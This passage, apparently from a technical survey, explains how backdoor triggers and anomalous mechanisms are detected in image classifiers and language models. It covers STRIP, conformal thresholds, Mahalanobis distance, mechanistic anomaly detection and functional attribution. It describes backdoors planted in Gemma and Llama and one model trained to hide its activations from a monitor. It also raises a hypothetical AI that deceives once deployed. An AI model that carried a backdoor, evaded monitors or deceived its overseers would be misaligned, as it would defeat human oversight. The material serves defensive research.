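STRIP averages the entropy, H, over all the blends. If a blend of clean signs gives the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its entropy is 1.30 bits. With a trigger, the probabilities might be 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, which gives an entropy of 0.09 bits. Low entropy is suspicious, so the anomaly score is −H.

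STRIP is meant to check whether the network's answers change from one blend to the next, but its formula measures how unsure the network is about each blend. If the network confidently labelled one blend of a clean picture "stop" and the next "warning", both entropies would be near zero, and the clean picture would raise an alarm. STRIP therefore works only if blending makes the network unsure about clean pictures, as it usually did in the experiments.

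Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures for each trigger. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, STRIP missed none of the triggered traffic signs or photographs. It missed 1.85% of the digits with the square trigger, so the abstract's overall figure of less than 1% does not hold for every trigger. Making the trigger 90% transparent hardly helped the attacker, since STRIP still missed only 0.10% of triggered photographs at 0.5% false alarms. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, but they added 6.1 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6 milliseconds.

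STRIP depends on the trigger working regardless of what else is in the picture. Gao and colleagues also built a backdoor meant to work on only seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Its attack success rate was 98.2% on those classes, but 19.7% on ships and 12.4% on trucks. Blending in another object can interfere with this kind of backdoor, making the prediction less fixed. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective here unless the defender already has triggered examples to study. An attacker who knows about STRIP may also try to train the network so that clean and triggered pictures have similar entropies, which is one of several ways to make a trigger look ordinary.

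### How current detectors perform

OpenOOD is a widely used benchmark for detecting out-of-distribution images. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes it as separating near cases, which are unseen classes similar to the training classes, from far cases, which differ much more in content. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 23 detectors on OpenOOD and two newer benchmarks, one medical and one industrial. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the detectors.

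| Detector | What it uses | OpenOOD | Medical | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Output | 0.815 | 0.578 | 0.731 |
| Energy | Output | 0.701 | 0.551 | 0.673 |
| GEN | Output | 0.858 | 0.579 | 0.743 |
| MDS++ | Distances between activations | 0.872 | 0.841 | 0.961 |
| PRISM | Activations from several layers | 0.904 | 0.949 | 0.966 |

GEN, a later refinement of softmax confidence, performed best on average among the detectors that used only the network's output, but it was barely better than guessing on medical images. Detectors that read activations did far better on those images, which is a good reason to want access to a network's internals. However, PRISM is Krumpl and colleagues' own method, and the averages include very different pictures that they added to the official tests.

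The averages also hide failures worse than guessing. On video frames from endoscopy, the AUROC was 0.40 for softmax confidence and 0.33 for energy, so both usually rated foreign pictures as more normal than the normal ones. For wheat grains in the industrial benchmark, energy scored 0.26. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.74, but a builder would need examples of anomalies to know that it should be reversed. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, energy scored 0.42 and softmax confidence 0.78. That test used one set of network weights, and energy may do better with others, but a builder who has to choose a detector before seeing any anomalies can't count on that. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduced the industrial pictures, also found that performance varied with the data, the network and the difficulty of the anomalies.

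Detectors may score well partly because the tests are easy. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet itself for anomalies. They examined pictures that earlier reviewers could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept 655 that clearly showed something else. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. These pictures come from the same source as the normal ones, so a detector can't succeed by picking up on a different camera or style.

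Rozumnyi and colleagues then measured the share of anomalies missed when 5% of normal pictures raise an alarm. With the same network and the best of 21 detectors for each test, the share was 1.2% for photographs of plants, 16.9% for NINCO (an earlier test whose makers had removed mislabelled pictures), and 65.0% for the new set. Choosing the best detector after seeing the results makes all three figures optimistic. Networks that match pictures with text did somewhat better when given a language model's suggested names for things outside the 1,000 classes, but no combination missed fewer than 51% of the anomalies in the new set.

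When given the correct names of the hidden objects, the best of these text-matching networks missed only 6%. It could tell a Denison barb from an electric ray once it had the name "Denison barb". The hard part was knowing which names to supply, and a builder facing unforeseen anomalies has the same problem.

These benchmarks test detectors on unfamiliar kinds of objects, not on backdoor triggers. A stop sign with a yellow sticker is still a stop sign, so a detector that scores well on OpenOOD may not flag it.

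### From scores to alarms

The builder usually has no reliable sample of future anomalies, so they typically choose an acceptable rate of false alarms and use the trusted set to find the threshold that gives it. With 1,000 trusted pictures and a target of 1%, the builder could set the threshold so that only the ten highest scores exceed it.

Gao and colleagues instead assumed that the entropies of clean pictures follow a bell curve, and calculated the threshold from its mean and standard deviation. This works less well when the target false alarm rate is very low. For the digits with the square trigger, the mean was 0.196 and the standard deviation 0.074. A target rate of 0.05% would put the threshold about 3.3 standard deviations below the mean, at roughly −0.05, and STRIP would never raise an alarm because entropy can't be negative.

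Conformal methods avoid having to assume a particular curve. They compare the new score with n trusted scores and calculate a p-value. For a score where high means unusual, the formula in *ConfHit* (2026) becomes

p = (1 + number of trusted scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

The detector raises an alarm if p is at most β, the false-alarm rate the builder will accept. With 999 trusted pictures and β = 1%, a new picture raises an alarm if no more than nine trusted pictures score at least as high, which puts it among the ten highest of the 1,000.

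A normal input raises an alarm with probability at most β if it and the trusted examples are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The new picture is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so its chance of being in the top ten is 10/1,000. This argument works for any scoring method, as long as the builder didn't train the detector on these trusted examples. A detector trained on them may give them lower scores than new normal pictures.

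The guarantee doesn't cover missed anomalies, so a detector that gave every picture a random score would still satisfy it. The number of trusted pictures also limits how rare false alarms can be, because with n trusted pictures the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the builder needs at least 9,999 trusted pictures, and with exactly that many, only a score higher than all of theirs will raise an alarm.

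The guarantee also holds only on average over all the trusted sets the builder might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, call this marginal validity and consider it relatively weak. If a firm has one trusted set of 999 pictures and sets β = 1%, its actual false-alarm rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Bates and colleagues developed a stricter method that accounts for the particular trusted set, and a way to bound the false-alarm rate at every threshold with a chosen level of confidence.

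### When normal data drift

Exchangeability fails when normal conditions change. If the car maker collected its trusted pictures in summer, pictures taken in January come from a different distribution. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms. If an ageing camera raises every score by 1, the false-alarm rate rises to 9%.

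Downward drift in the scores is harder to notice than upward drift. If every score falls by 1, false alarms almost disappear, which operators may see as an improvement. But an anomaly that would have scored 3 now scores 2 and raises no alarm. The builder should therefore investigate an unusually low rate of alarms as well as an unusually high one.

Some changes are predictable enough to correct for. *ConfHit* cites work that extends conformal p-values to covariate shifts, such as snow on road signs. The method basically gives more weight to trusted examples that resemble current conditions, so the few snowy pictures in the trusted set count for more in January. It requires a good estimate of how much more common snow has become, and it doesn't work if the trusted set contains no snow.

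The builder can also replace old trusted examples with recent ones. Somebody then has to check the new examples, or an attacker could add pictures containing the trigger to the set that defines normal.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Most inputs in ordinary use are normal, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a fleet of cars classifies 1,000,000 signs, 10 of which carry a trigger, and the detector flags 95% of triggered signs and 1% of normal ones. It would produce about 9.5 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

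| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | About 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 9.5 | About 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | About 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 9.5 | About 10 | 49% |

In general, if a fraction r of inputs carry a trigger, the true-positive rate is t and the false-positive rate is f, then the share of alarms that are true is

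r × t / (r × t + (1 − r) × f).

When triggers are this rare, improving the detection rate t hardly matters. Raising it from 95% to 100% adds half a true alarm per million signs, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% removes 9,900 false ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues, like many others, compare detectors at the 5% false-alarm rate in the first row, which would be far too high for this task.

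AUROC doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, so it can't reveal this problem. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are true against the share of anomalies caught. They used softmax confidence to find the 1.7% of digits that a classifier had misread. The AUROC was 0.97, which looks nearly perfect, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.48. Random scores would have given about 0.017, so the detector was useful but far from perfect.

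Most tests are also too small to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough for rare attacks. Gao and colleagues found settings at which STRIP made no errors on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered traffic signs. But a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.15% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 2,000 clean signs, and it would raise about 1,500 on a million. STRIP's true rate may be far lower, since the clean and triggered entropies in some of their tests were very far apart. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.01% would require about 30,000 clean signs without a false alarm.

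If a person takes one minute to check each alarm, finding nine or ten triggered signs among 10,000 false alarms takes 167 hours. Reviewers will also become less careful as they go. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues asked for few false alarms because of this alarm fatigue, which lowers the detection rate of the whole system below 95%. If tired reviewers dismiss half of the true alarms, the system catches fewer than five of the ten triggers.

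Requiring two checks to flag an input before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 1% and their mistakes are independent, only 0.01% of normal inputs will be flagged by both. A car might, for example, require alarms on two frames of the same sign. But two frames taken a fraction of a second apart are almost the same picture, so whatever caused a false alarm on the first will probably cause one on the second. Requiring both alarms also means that a backdoor trigger goes undetected if either check misses it.

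### What happens after an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to abstain, or give no answer. A medical tool can do this and pass the scan to a radiologist, which is easy when the scan can wait.

If the alarm goes off while the car is moving, the car needs a fallback, such as a stored map of speed limits or a lower speed until the next clear sign. The fallback should not depend on the suspect classifier, and a second classifier from the same contractor might contain the same backdoor. Calling the driver is another option, but if the driver needs four seconds to take over at 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 110 metres first.

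The right threshold depends on how much harm or disruption these responses cause. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the fleet has about 1,050 false alarms for every true one. That may be acceptable for preventing a crash if each alarm only makes a car slow down for a few seconds. But if each alarm makes a car brake hard on a motorway, the false alarms could cause more crashes than the triggers would. A fallback that does little harm lets the builder use a more sensitive detector. It also limits the harm someone can do by putting up strange posters to set off alarms.

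A confirmed trigger calls for a stronger response than an unfamiliar picture. Gao and colleagues point out that when an input behaves like a triggered one, the model very likely has a backdoor. Refusing the picture leaves the backdoor in every car with the same classifier, so the manufacturer should take the classifier out of service until somebody has examined it.

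## Detecting unusual internal states

If the contractor lets the car maker inspect the sign classifier's inner layers, the car maker can score the network's activations as well as its inputs and outputs. In Krumpl and colleagues' comparison, detectors that read activations did far better on medical images than those that used only the output. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) suggest this is because training fits the output closely to the known labels, so a classifier can be very confident about a strange picture that lies far from the boundary between two labels. The activations may still show that the picture is strange.

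### Distance from normal activations

A layer with 512 activations turns each picture into a point in a 512-dimensional space. The builder can record the points for trusted pictures and measure how far a new picture's point is from them. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) applies this to medical imaging. The inner layers of a network that classifies diseases produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where in the scan a pattern occurs. The method averages each map into a single number and uses these averages as the point's coordinates.

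Ordinary distance works badly here because some activations vary a lot among normal pictures and others hardly vary at all. The Mahalanobis distance, which Torens and colleagues used for their four image properties, corrects for this. Suppose a layer has just two activations, a and b. Over normal pictures both average 0, their variances are 4 and 0.25, and they are uncorrelated. The squared distance from the mean is then

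d² = a²/4 + b²/0.25.

The squared distance is 16/4 = 4 for the point (4, 0) and 4/0.25 = 16 for (0, 2). If the activations follow bell curves, 99% of normal pictures have a squared distance below 9.21. A detector with this threshold flags (0, 2) because it is four standard deviations from the mean, and accepts (4, 0) because it is only two. It does this even though (0, 2) is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance.

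A classifier has several classes, and its activations are usually correlated. Lee and colleagues therefore use the score

M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Here f(x) is the list of activations for picture x, and μ_c is the average list for class c. The covariance matrix Σ, which is the same for all classes, describes how much each activation varies within a class and how the activations vary together. The formula takes the smallest distance because a normal picture only has to resemble one class.

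The score assumes that each class's activations follow a bell-shaped distribution and that these distributions all have the same shape. Lee and colleagues point out that, if this is true, the ideal classifier has the same mathematical form as a softmax classifier. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, because a softmax classifier's activations can also have quite different distributions.

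One test of the Mahalanobis score used a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with house numbers as the anomalies and a 5% false-alarm rate. Softmax confidence caught 32% of the house numbers, and the Mahalanobis score on the last inner layer caught 55%. Two refinements together raised this to 96%. One combines the scores from several layers. The other changes each picture slightly in the direction that lowers its score, which helps because normal pictures' scores usually fall faster than those of anomalies.

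### When the bell curve fits badly

Later tests showed that the Mahalanobis score works very well on some networks and poorly on others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, the test set with hand-checked labels. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the score missed 31% of the anomalies with one network and 58% with the other, although the second was the better classifier.

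They traced the problem to the length of the activation vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If the activations, about 1,000 of them, followed a bell curve, the lengths within a class would be similar. In the second network, they varied widely both within and between classes. Pictures with longer vectors got higher anomaly scores, whether or not the pictures were normal. This also explains why the detector often accepts completely black or single-colour images, which produce small activations.

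The fix is to divide each vector by its length before calculating anything else. The vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only the direction matters. Müller and Hein tested this on 44 ImageNet networks and found that it consistently improved detection. It helps less when the lengths already vary as the bell curve predicts.

A builder can also measure how far a picture is from its nearest trusted neighbours, which avoids assuming that the trusted data has a particular shape. Suppose the trusted speed-limit signs form two groups, with daytime pictures around (−5, 0) and night-time pictures around (5, 0). Their average is (0, 0), so a picture that lands there has a Mahalanobis distance of 0 from the class mean, even though no normal picture lands nearby. Its nearest trusted neighbours are about 5 away, so it looks unusual by this measure.

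Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use this kind of distance. They also divide each activation vector by its length, which gives a vector z, and then sort the stored examples by their distance from z. The anomaly score is the distance to the k-th nearest one:

r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖.

With k = 50, the value used in the CIFAR-10 tests, a single stray stored example can't make the region around it look normal. The detector has to store a vector for every example, but software can search even very large collections in milliseconds.

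On the same CIFAR-10 network, again at a 5% false-alarm rate, the nearest-neighbour score missed an average of 29% of anomalies across five datasets, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score missed fewer anomalies on three of the five datasets, including house numbers (9% against 28%), but it missed 84% of pictures of places, compared with 48% for nearest neighbours. Sun and colleagues compared their method with the older Mahalanobis score. Müller and Hein report that their corrected version of the Mahalanobis score outperforms detectors based on the angle between activation vectors, which include nearest-neighbour search on normalised vectors.

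These scores can expose a backdoor if triggered pictures produce activations unlike those of clean pictures. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two methods for finding poisoned training examples, depend on the same kind of separation. But if a stop sign with a yellow sticker produces activations close to those of ordinary speed-limit signs, the detector accepts it.

### Flagging an unusual reason for an output

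In 2022 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a more ambitious kind of detector in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it holds internally. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processes inside the model, which may occur even when the input looks ordinary. A strange input may be harmless if the model handles it in the usual way.

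In Christiano's example, cameras are pointed at a diamond in a vault, and an AI model predicts that they will still show the diamond in an hour. Normally, the model predicts this because the diamond will still be there. But it might also predict this because a thief will swap the diamond for a fake between two frames, or tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures are identical in all these cases, so nobody can tell the cases apart from the output. The proposal is to find the normal explanation for the prediction on a set of trusted cases, and then check whether it also explains the prediction in the new case.

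The same idea applies to the sign classifier. Suppose we could divide its reasons for answering "speed limit" on the trusted set as follows, using invented numbers.

| Reason for the answer | Share of "speed limit" answers |
|---|---|
| The digits on the sign | 70% |
| The shape and border of the sign | 29.7% |
| The back of a familiar type of post | 0.2% |
| A yellow square | 0.1% |

The yellow square is in the table because a few triggered pictures might have slipped into the trusted set. To allow for this, the builder using Christiano's method chooses a small number ε that is larger than the share of bad reasons. The method then treats any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the answers as possibly the complete set of good ones. The detector raises an alarm if any of these sets fails to explain the new answer.

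With ε = 0.15%, a set of reasons must cover 99.85% of the answers. The first three reasons cover 99.9%, so the detector can leave out the yellow square, and it flags answers that depend on it. It can't leave out the post, because the other three reasons cover only 99.8%. With ε = 0.5%, the first two reasons are enough, so the detector also flags answers that depend on the post. A builder who overestimates the share of bad reasons will therefore get more false alarms about rare but legitimate reasons.

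The method can work without anyone understanding these reasons. In principle, a program finds the explanation and checks whether it applies, and the explanation could be a calculation too large for a person to follow. An alarm means only that the usual mechanism doesn't account for the answer. People can then investigate, which is a much smaller job than working out everything the network does. They do have to make sure that nearly all the trusted answers were produced for good reasons, because the detector treats the common reasons as normal.

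The main difficulty, which Christiano acknowledged at the time, is that nobody had a satisfactory definition of an explanation. He also thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for a large model would prove impossible. Another problem is that an unusual reason can be a good one. If the trusted cases include no attempted robberies, and the AI then plans a clever defence that stops a thief, the detector may flag the plan as readily as it would flag tampering with the cameras. Jenner's distinction applies here too, since the false alarm is tolerable only if the owner is content to refuse or review everything unfamiliar.

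Christiano suggested backdoors as a test case because researchers can plant a second mechanism and know exactly when it is active. To make the test hard, the defender should choose a detection method before the attacker decides how to plant the backdoor. He still expected detection in this test to be far easier than finding a backdoor before anyone has used the trigger, because the defender sees the triggered input.

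He worried more about an AI system that answers honestly during training because it expects to be shut down otherwise, then starts deceiving people once it is in use. He hoped a detector could pick up the change in mechanism early enough for people to shut the system down and retrain it.

### EleutherAI's quirky models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested simple detectors on "quirky" language models, which it had trained to use two different methods for answering the same questions. The model should answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. For addition problems, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The detector is given trusted examples of the model's behaviour on Alice prompts and has to flag its behaviour on Bob prompts.

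In a first experiment in 2023, a detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95. But every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one the name Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the task harder by using 16 names for each character. The trusted examples were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test questions were hard and used the twelve other names for each character. A detector therefore had to respond only to the change in method, not to changes in name or difficulty. On most tasks, adding names made detection worse, often by a lot.

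The team tried many combinations of features and scores. The simplest used the model's activations and the Mahalanobis distance. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much replacing part of the model's activity with its average would change the final answer. This is closer to Christiano's idea, because it measures what contributes to the answer as well as what is active. The team also tried sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as features, only a few of which are active at once, and normalising flows, which convert activations into a simpler distribution.

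The table gives the average AUROC for several detectors that had access only to trusted examples before the test.

| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution patching | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution patching | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
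| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | not reported | 0.737 |

The local outlier factor compares the density of points around a case with the density around its neighbours. With this score, attribution patching was slightly better than activations on Mistral and slightly worse on Llama. These small differences mean little, especially since an earlier EleutherAI report gave 0.871 for activations on Mistral with the Mahalanobis distance. In that report, attribution did notably better on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, but combining attribution with activations did not help much.

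The sparse autoencoder also gave almost the same results as the raw activations. Across tasks and layers, its scores had a 0.99 correlation with those of the basic Mahalanobis detector. So most of these detectors probably detected the same differences, and running several together would add little protection.

Detectors did better when they could also use the whole batch of unlabelled test cases. The best one looks for directions in which the test cases vary more than the trusted ones, and it reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It suits an audit of stored records but can't stop the first anomalous answer, because it needs a batch before it can score anything.

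The averages hide a sharp divide between tasks. The next table averages over the detectors for each task.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | Yes |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | Yes |
| Population of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 | No |
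| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 | No |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | No |

We can learn little from the last three Llama results, because a detector can't find a second method that the model never properly learned. The science questions were also flawed. The correct answer was "true" for nearly all the easy questions and "false" for nearly all the hard ones, so normal behaviour looked different in the test. But Llama did learn Bob's rule for populations and sentiment, and the detectors were still little better than guessing on those two tasks.

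In a follow-up, EleutherAI found that one measurement explained most of this variation. It is the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, divided by the total variance of the activations. When this ratio was high, the Mahalanobis detector usually worked, and when it was very low, the detector usually failed. Llama had lower ratios than Mistral, possibly in part because it was less confident when following Bob's rule. A defender can't check the ratio in advance, because calculating it requires examples of the anomaly.

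Johnston and colleagues leave open whether detection gets harder as models improve. It was harder on Llama, the more capable of the two models, but they note that a comparison of two models can't establish a trend. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these detectors don't reliably catch. It gave the work a lower priority until somebody had a substantially new idea.

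Even the successful cases are ambiguous. On Mistral, the basic detector separated Bob's prompts from Alice's about as well when both characters gave the same answer (AUROC 0.828) as when they disagreed (0.790). Christiano's proposal requires detection even when the answers match, because Bob may be right for the wrong reason. But the detector may also have been responding to a trace of the character's name unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

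### Functional attribution

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make small changes to the model's weights and look at which answers become less certain together. If two pictures depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should affect both. A clean speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a yellow sticker may get the same label, but a change that makes the network worse at reading digits should affect only the speed-limit sign.

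The method has five steps:

1. The defender takes the finished model and a set of trusted examples, and divides the examples into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. For each reference example and each new input, the defender records the model's own answer. The method doesn't need the correct answer.
3. A program changes the weights many times in small random steps. It also adjusts them to keep performance on the sampling set good and pulls them back towards their original values, so every version stays close to the original model.
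4. For each version, the program calculates the loss on every input, which is −log of the probability that this version gives to the original answer. The loss rises as the model becomes less sure of that answer.
5. The program measures how closely the losses of a new input rise and fall with those of the reference examples. A weak connection raises an alarm.

Here is an example with four versions of the sign classifier and invented losses. The original network labels all three pictures "speed limit".

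| Version of the weights | Trusted speed-limit sign | New speed-limit sign | Stop sign with a yellow sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The losses on the new speed-limit sign are always twice those on the trusted one, so their correlation is 1. The correlation between the losses on the trusted sign and those on the stickered stop sign is 0.

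In the basic version, the score is the average correlation with the n reference examples:

D(x) = (1/n) × Σ Corr(ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x; w)).

Here ℓ(zᵢ; w) is the loss on reference example zᵢ with weights w, ℓ(x; w) is the loss on the new input, and the correlation is over all versions of the weights. A low D(x) is suspicious, so the anomaly score is −D(x). For image classifiers, averaging within each class and keeping the highest average can work better, because the loss on a clean stop sign only needs to correlate with the losses on other stop signs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues prefer correlation to covariance because the losses on anomalous inputs often vary widely, and this variation can dominate the covariance.

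### Why a backdoor might be separate

The theoretical argument concerns how sensitive the model is to changes in its weights. Changing the weights in some directions, called sharp directions, quickly damages performance on clean inputs. In flat directions, the weights can change a good deal with almost no effect on that performance. An attacker wants a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy alone, so the backdoor should mostly lie in flat directions.

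Let gᵢ be the rate at which the loss on one input changes along direction i, and hᵢ the same rate for another input. The covariance of their losses is then approximately

Σ σᵢ gᵢ hᵢ, where σᵢ = 1/(βλᵢ + γ).

λᵢ measures how sharp the direction is, and β and γ are settings that keep the altered weights close to the original ones. If a clean input depends only on sharp directions and a triggered input only on flat ones, then gᵢ or hᵢ is zero in every term, so the sum is zero and the losses are uncorrelated.

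The division is less clean in real models. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights that classifies small pictures of digits. For clean inputs, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared rates of change, while triggered inputs required 1,605. The team also derived a number that must exceed 1 for detection to work, and it came to 1.15, a narrow margin. They note that larger models may behave differently, and that the approximation behind the formula isn't strictly valid for neural networks.

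The argument also seems stronger for a backdoor added to a finished model than for one present from the start of training. In the second case, the network could learn to use some of the same weights for the backdoor and the normal task. Experiments would have to show how often this happens.

### Results on BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench is a public benchmark that provides image classifiers with backdoors already in them, along with published results for 15 defences. It rates each defence by how much it reduces the attack success rate and how much accuracy on clean pictures it costs. The defence effectiveness rating is

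R = (max(0, fall in attack success rate) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2.

Suppose a defence cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%. Its rating is (0.90 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.935. Doing nothing scores 0.5. Rejecting every picture would score 0.51 here, because it stops the attack but also cuts clean accuracy to zero.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran 25 tests of seven kinds of attack on four datasets, with a poisoning rate of 5%. STRIP, which blends pictures to expose a trigger, was the strongest of the seven existing defences they compared.

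| Dataset | STRIP | Functional attribution, best version overall | Functional attribution, simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.938 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.919 | 0.862 |
| German traffic signs | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.976 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.914 | 0.784 |
| All 25 tests | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.890 |

The best version groups the reference examples by class and lowers the score when two sets of losses differ in level or spread. It is more consistent than STRIP. WaNet is an attack that slightly warps the whole picture instead of adding a patch. Against it on CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.50, which is no better than chance, and the new method scored 0.908. Blending probably destroys the warp, which would stop the trigger from working and leave STRIP with nothing to detect.

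These ratings are somewhat optimistic. For each detector that scores inputs, including STRIP, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating. A car maker without triggered pictures couldn't do this. It also wouldn't know in advance which version of the method to choose, and on traffic signs the simple average did better than the version that was best overall. The tests also left out the patch attack from *BadNets* because the researchers could not reproduce the success rates that BackdoorBench reports for it.

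At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the ratings were much closer, with 0.63 for functional attribution and 0.59 for the best existing defence. Part of this fall may come from the rating itself. A backdoor planted with very few examples may work only some of the time, and stopping an attack that usually fails can't raise a defence's rating much. If an attack succeeds 40% of the time without a defence, even a perfect defence scores only 0.70.

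### Results on language models

The same researchers planted backdoors in two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. When the trigger was present, the model replied with a fixed hostile sentence. The simplest trigger was a special tag in the prompt. In a harder case, it was a short biography indicating that the user was a software engineer.

They also trained one model to disguise its backdoor by penalizing it whenever triggered inputs received high Mahalanobis scores in any of eight layers. The model learned to produce the hostile sentence while keeping its activations close to normal. The table gives each detector's AUROC at the end of training.

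| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis with normalised length | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, tag with disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

TED compares an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer. All the detectors did fairly well with the plain tag, but only functional attribution did well in every test. Its advantage was largest when the model had to infer the user's job from context.

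Functional attribution's AUROC of 1.000 on the disguised model is less convincing than it appears, because the model was trained to evade the ordinary Mahalanobis score, not functional attribution. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 0.660 on this model, compared with 0.943 for the plain tag. TED, which also uses activations, still reached 0.910. An attacker who knew about functional attribution could try to train a model in which triggered and clean losses rise and fall together, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues do not report a test of this.

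The backdoored behaviour was also crude. The triggered models always gave the same hostile sentence, so a filter that searched for it would have perfectly separated the triggered responses from the rest. A real attacker would presumably choose an output that looks normal.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They applied the method to a quirky model that judges addition, where both Alice and Bob answer only "True" or "False". With Alice's examples as the trusted set, it separated the two characters perfectly. But the version they used needs the whole batch of test cases at once, and the test questions were no harder than the training questions. EleutherAI's simpler detectors had also reached an AUROC of 1.000 on addition. The population and sentiment tasks would be a more informative test, because those detectors failed on them with Llama.

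### Running cost and limits

Functional attribution takes much more computing than measuring a distance between activations. The figures below are for a single H100, a powerful data-centre chip.

| Model | Method | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | STRIP | 3 milliseconds |
| Image classifier | Functional attribution, 250 versions of the weights | about 15 milliseconds |
| Image classifier | Functional attribution, 2,000 versions | 120 milliseconds |
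| Gemma 2 2B | Detectors that read activations | about 0.1 seconds |
| Gemma 2 2B | Functional attribution, 1,000 versions | 12 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Functional attribution, 1,000 versions | 26 seconds |

In a test on the image classifier, using 250 altered versions of the network instead of 2,000 made little difference to detection. But these times come from scoring large batches, where the weights are changed only once per version for the whole batch. A car has to classify one sign at a time, so it would have to store every altered version or repeat the sampling for each sign. This would be less of a problem for a hospital that can wait overnight for a batch of scans.

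The defender also needs full access to the weights, so a customer who can only send inputs to somebody else's model can't use the method. The trusted set can be small. In one image test, 50 examples were enough for a class-based version of the score to reach an AUROC of 0.988. But the model must handle those examples by its normal mechanism, and a correct answer doesn't prove that it did. When 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger, the AUROC of the simple average fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

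For ordinary unfamiliar inputs, functional attribution may not justify the extra computation. On OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark, it had an AUROC of 0.865 for anomalies similar to the training classes and 0.904 for very different ones, compared with 0.906 and 0.930 for the nearest-neighbour score.

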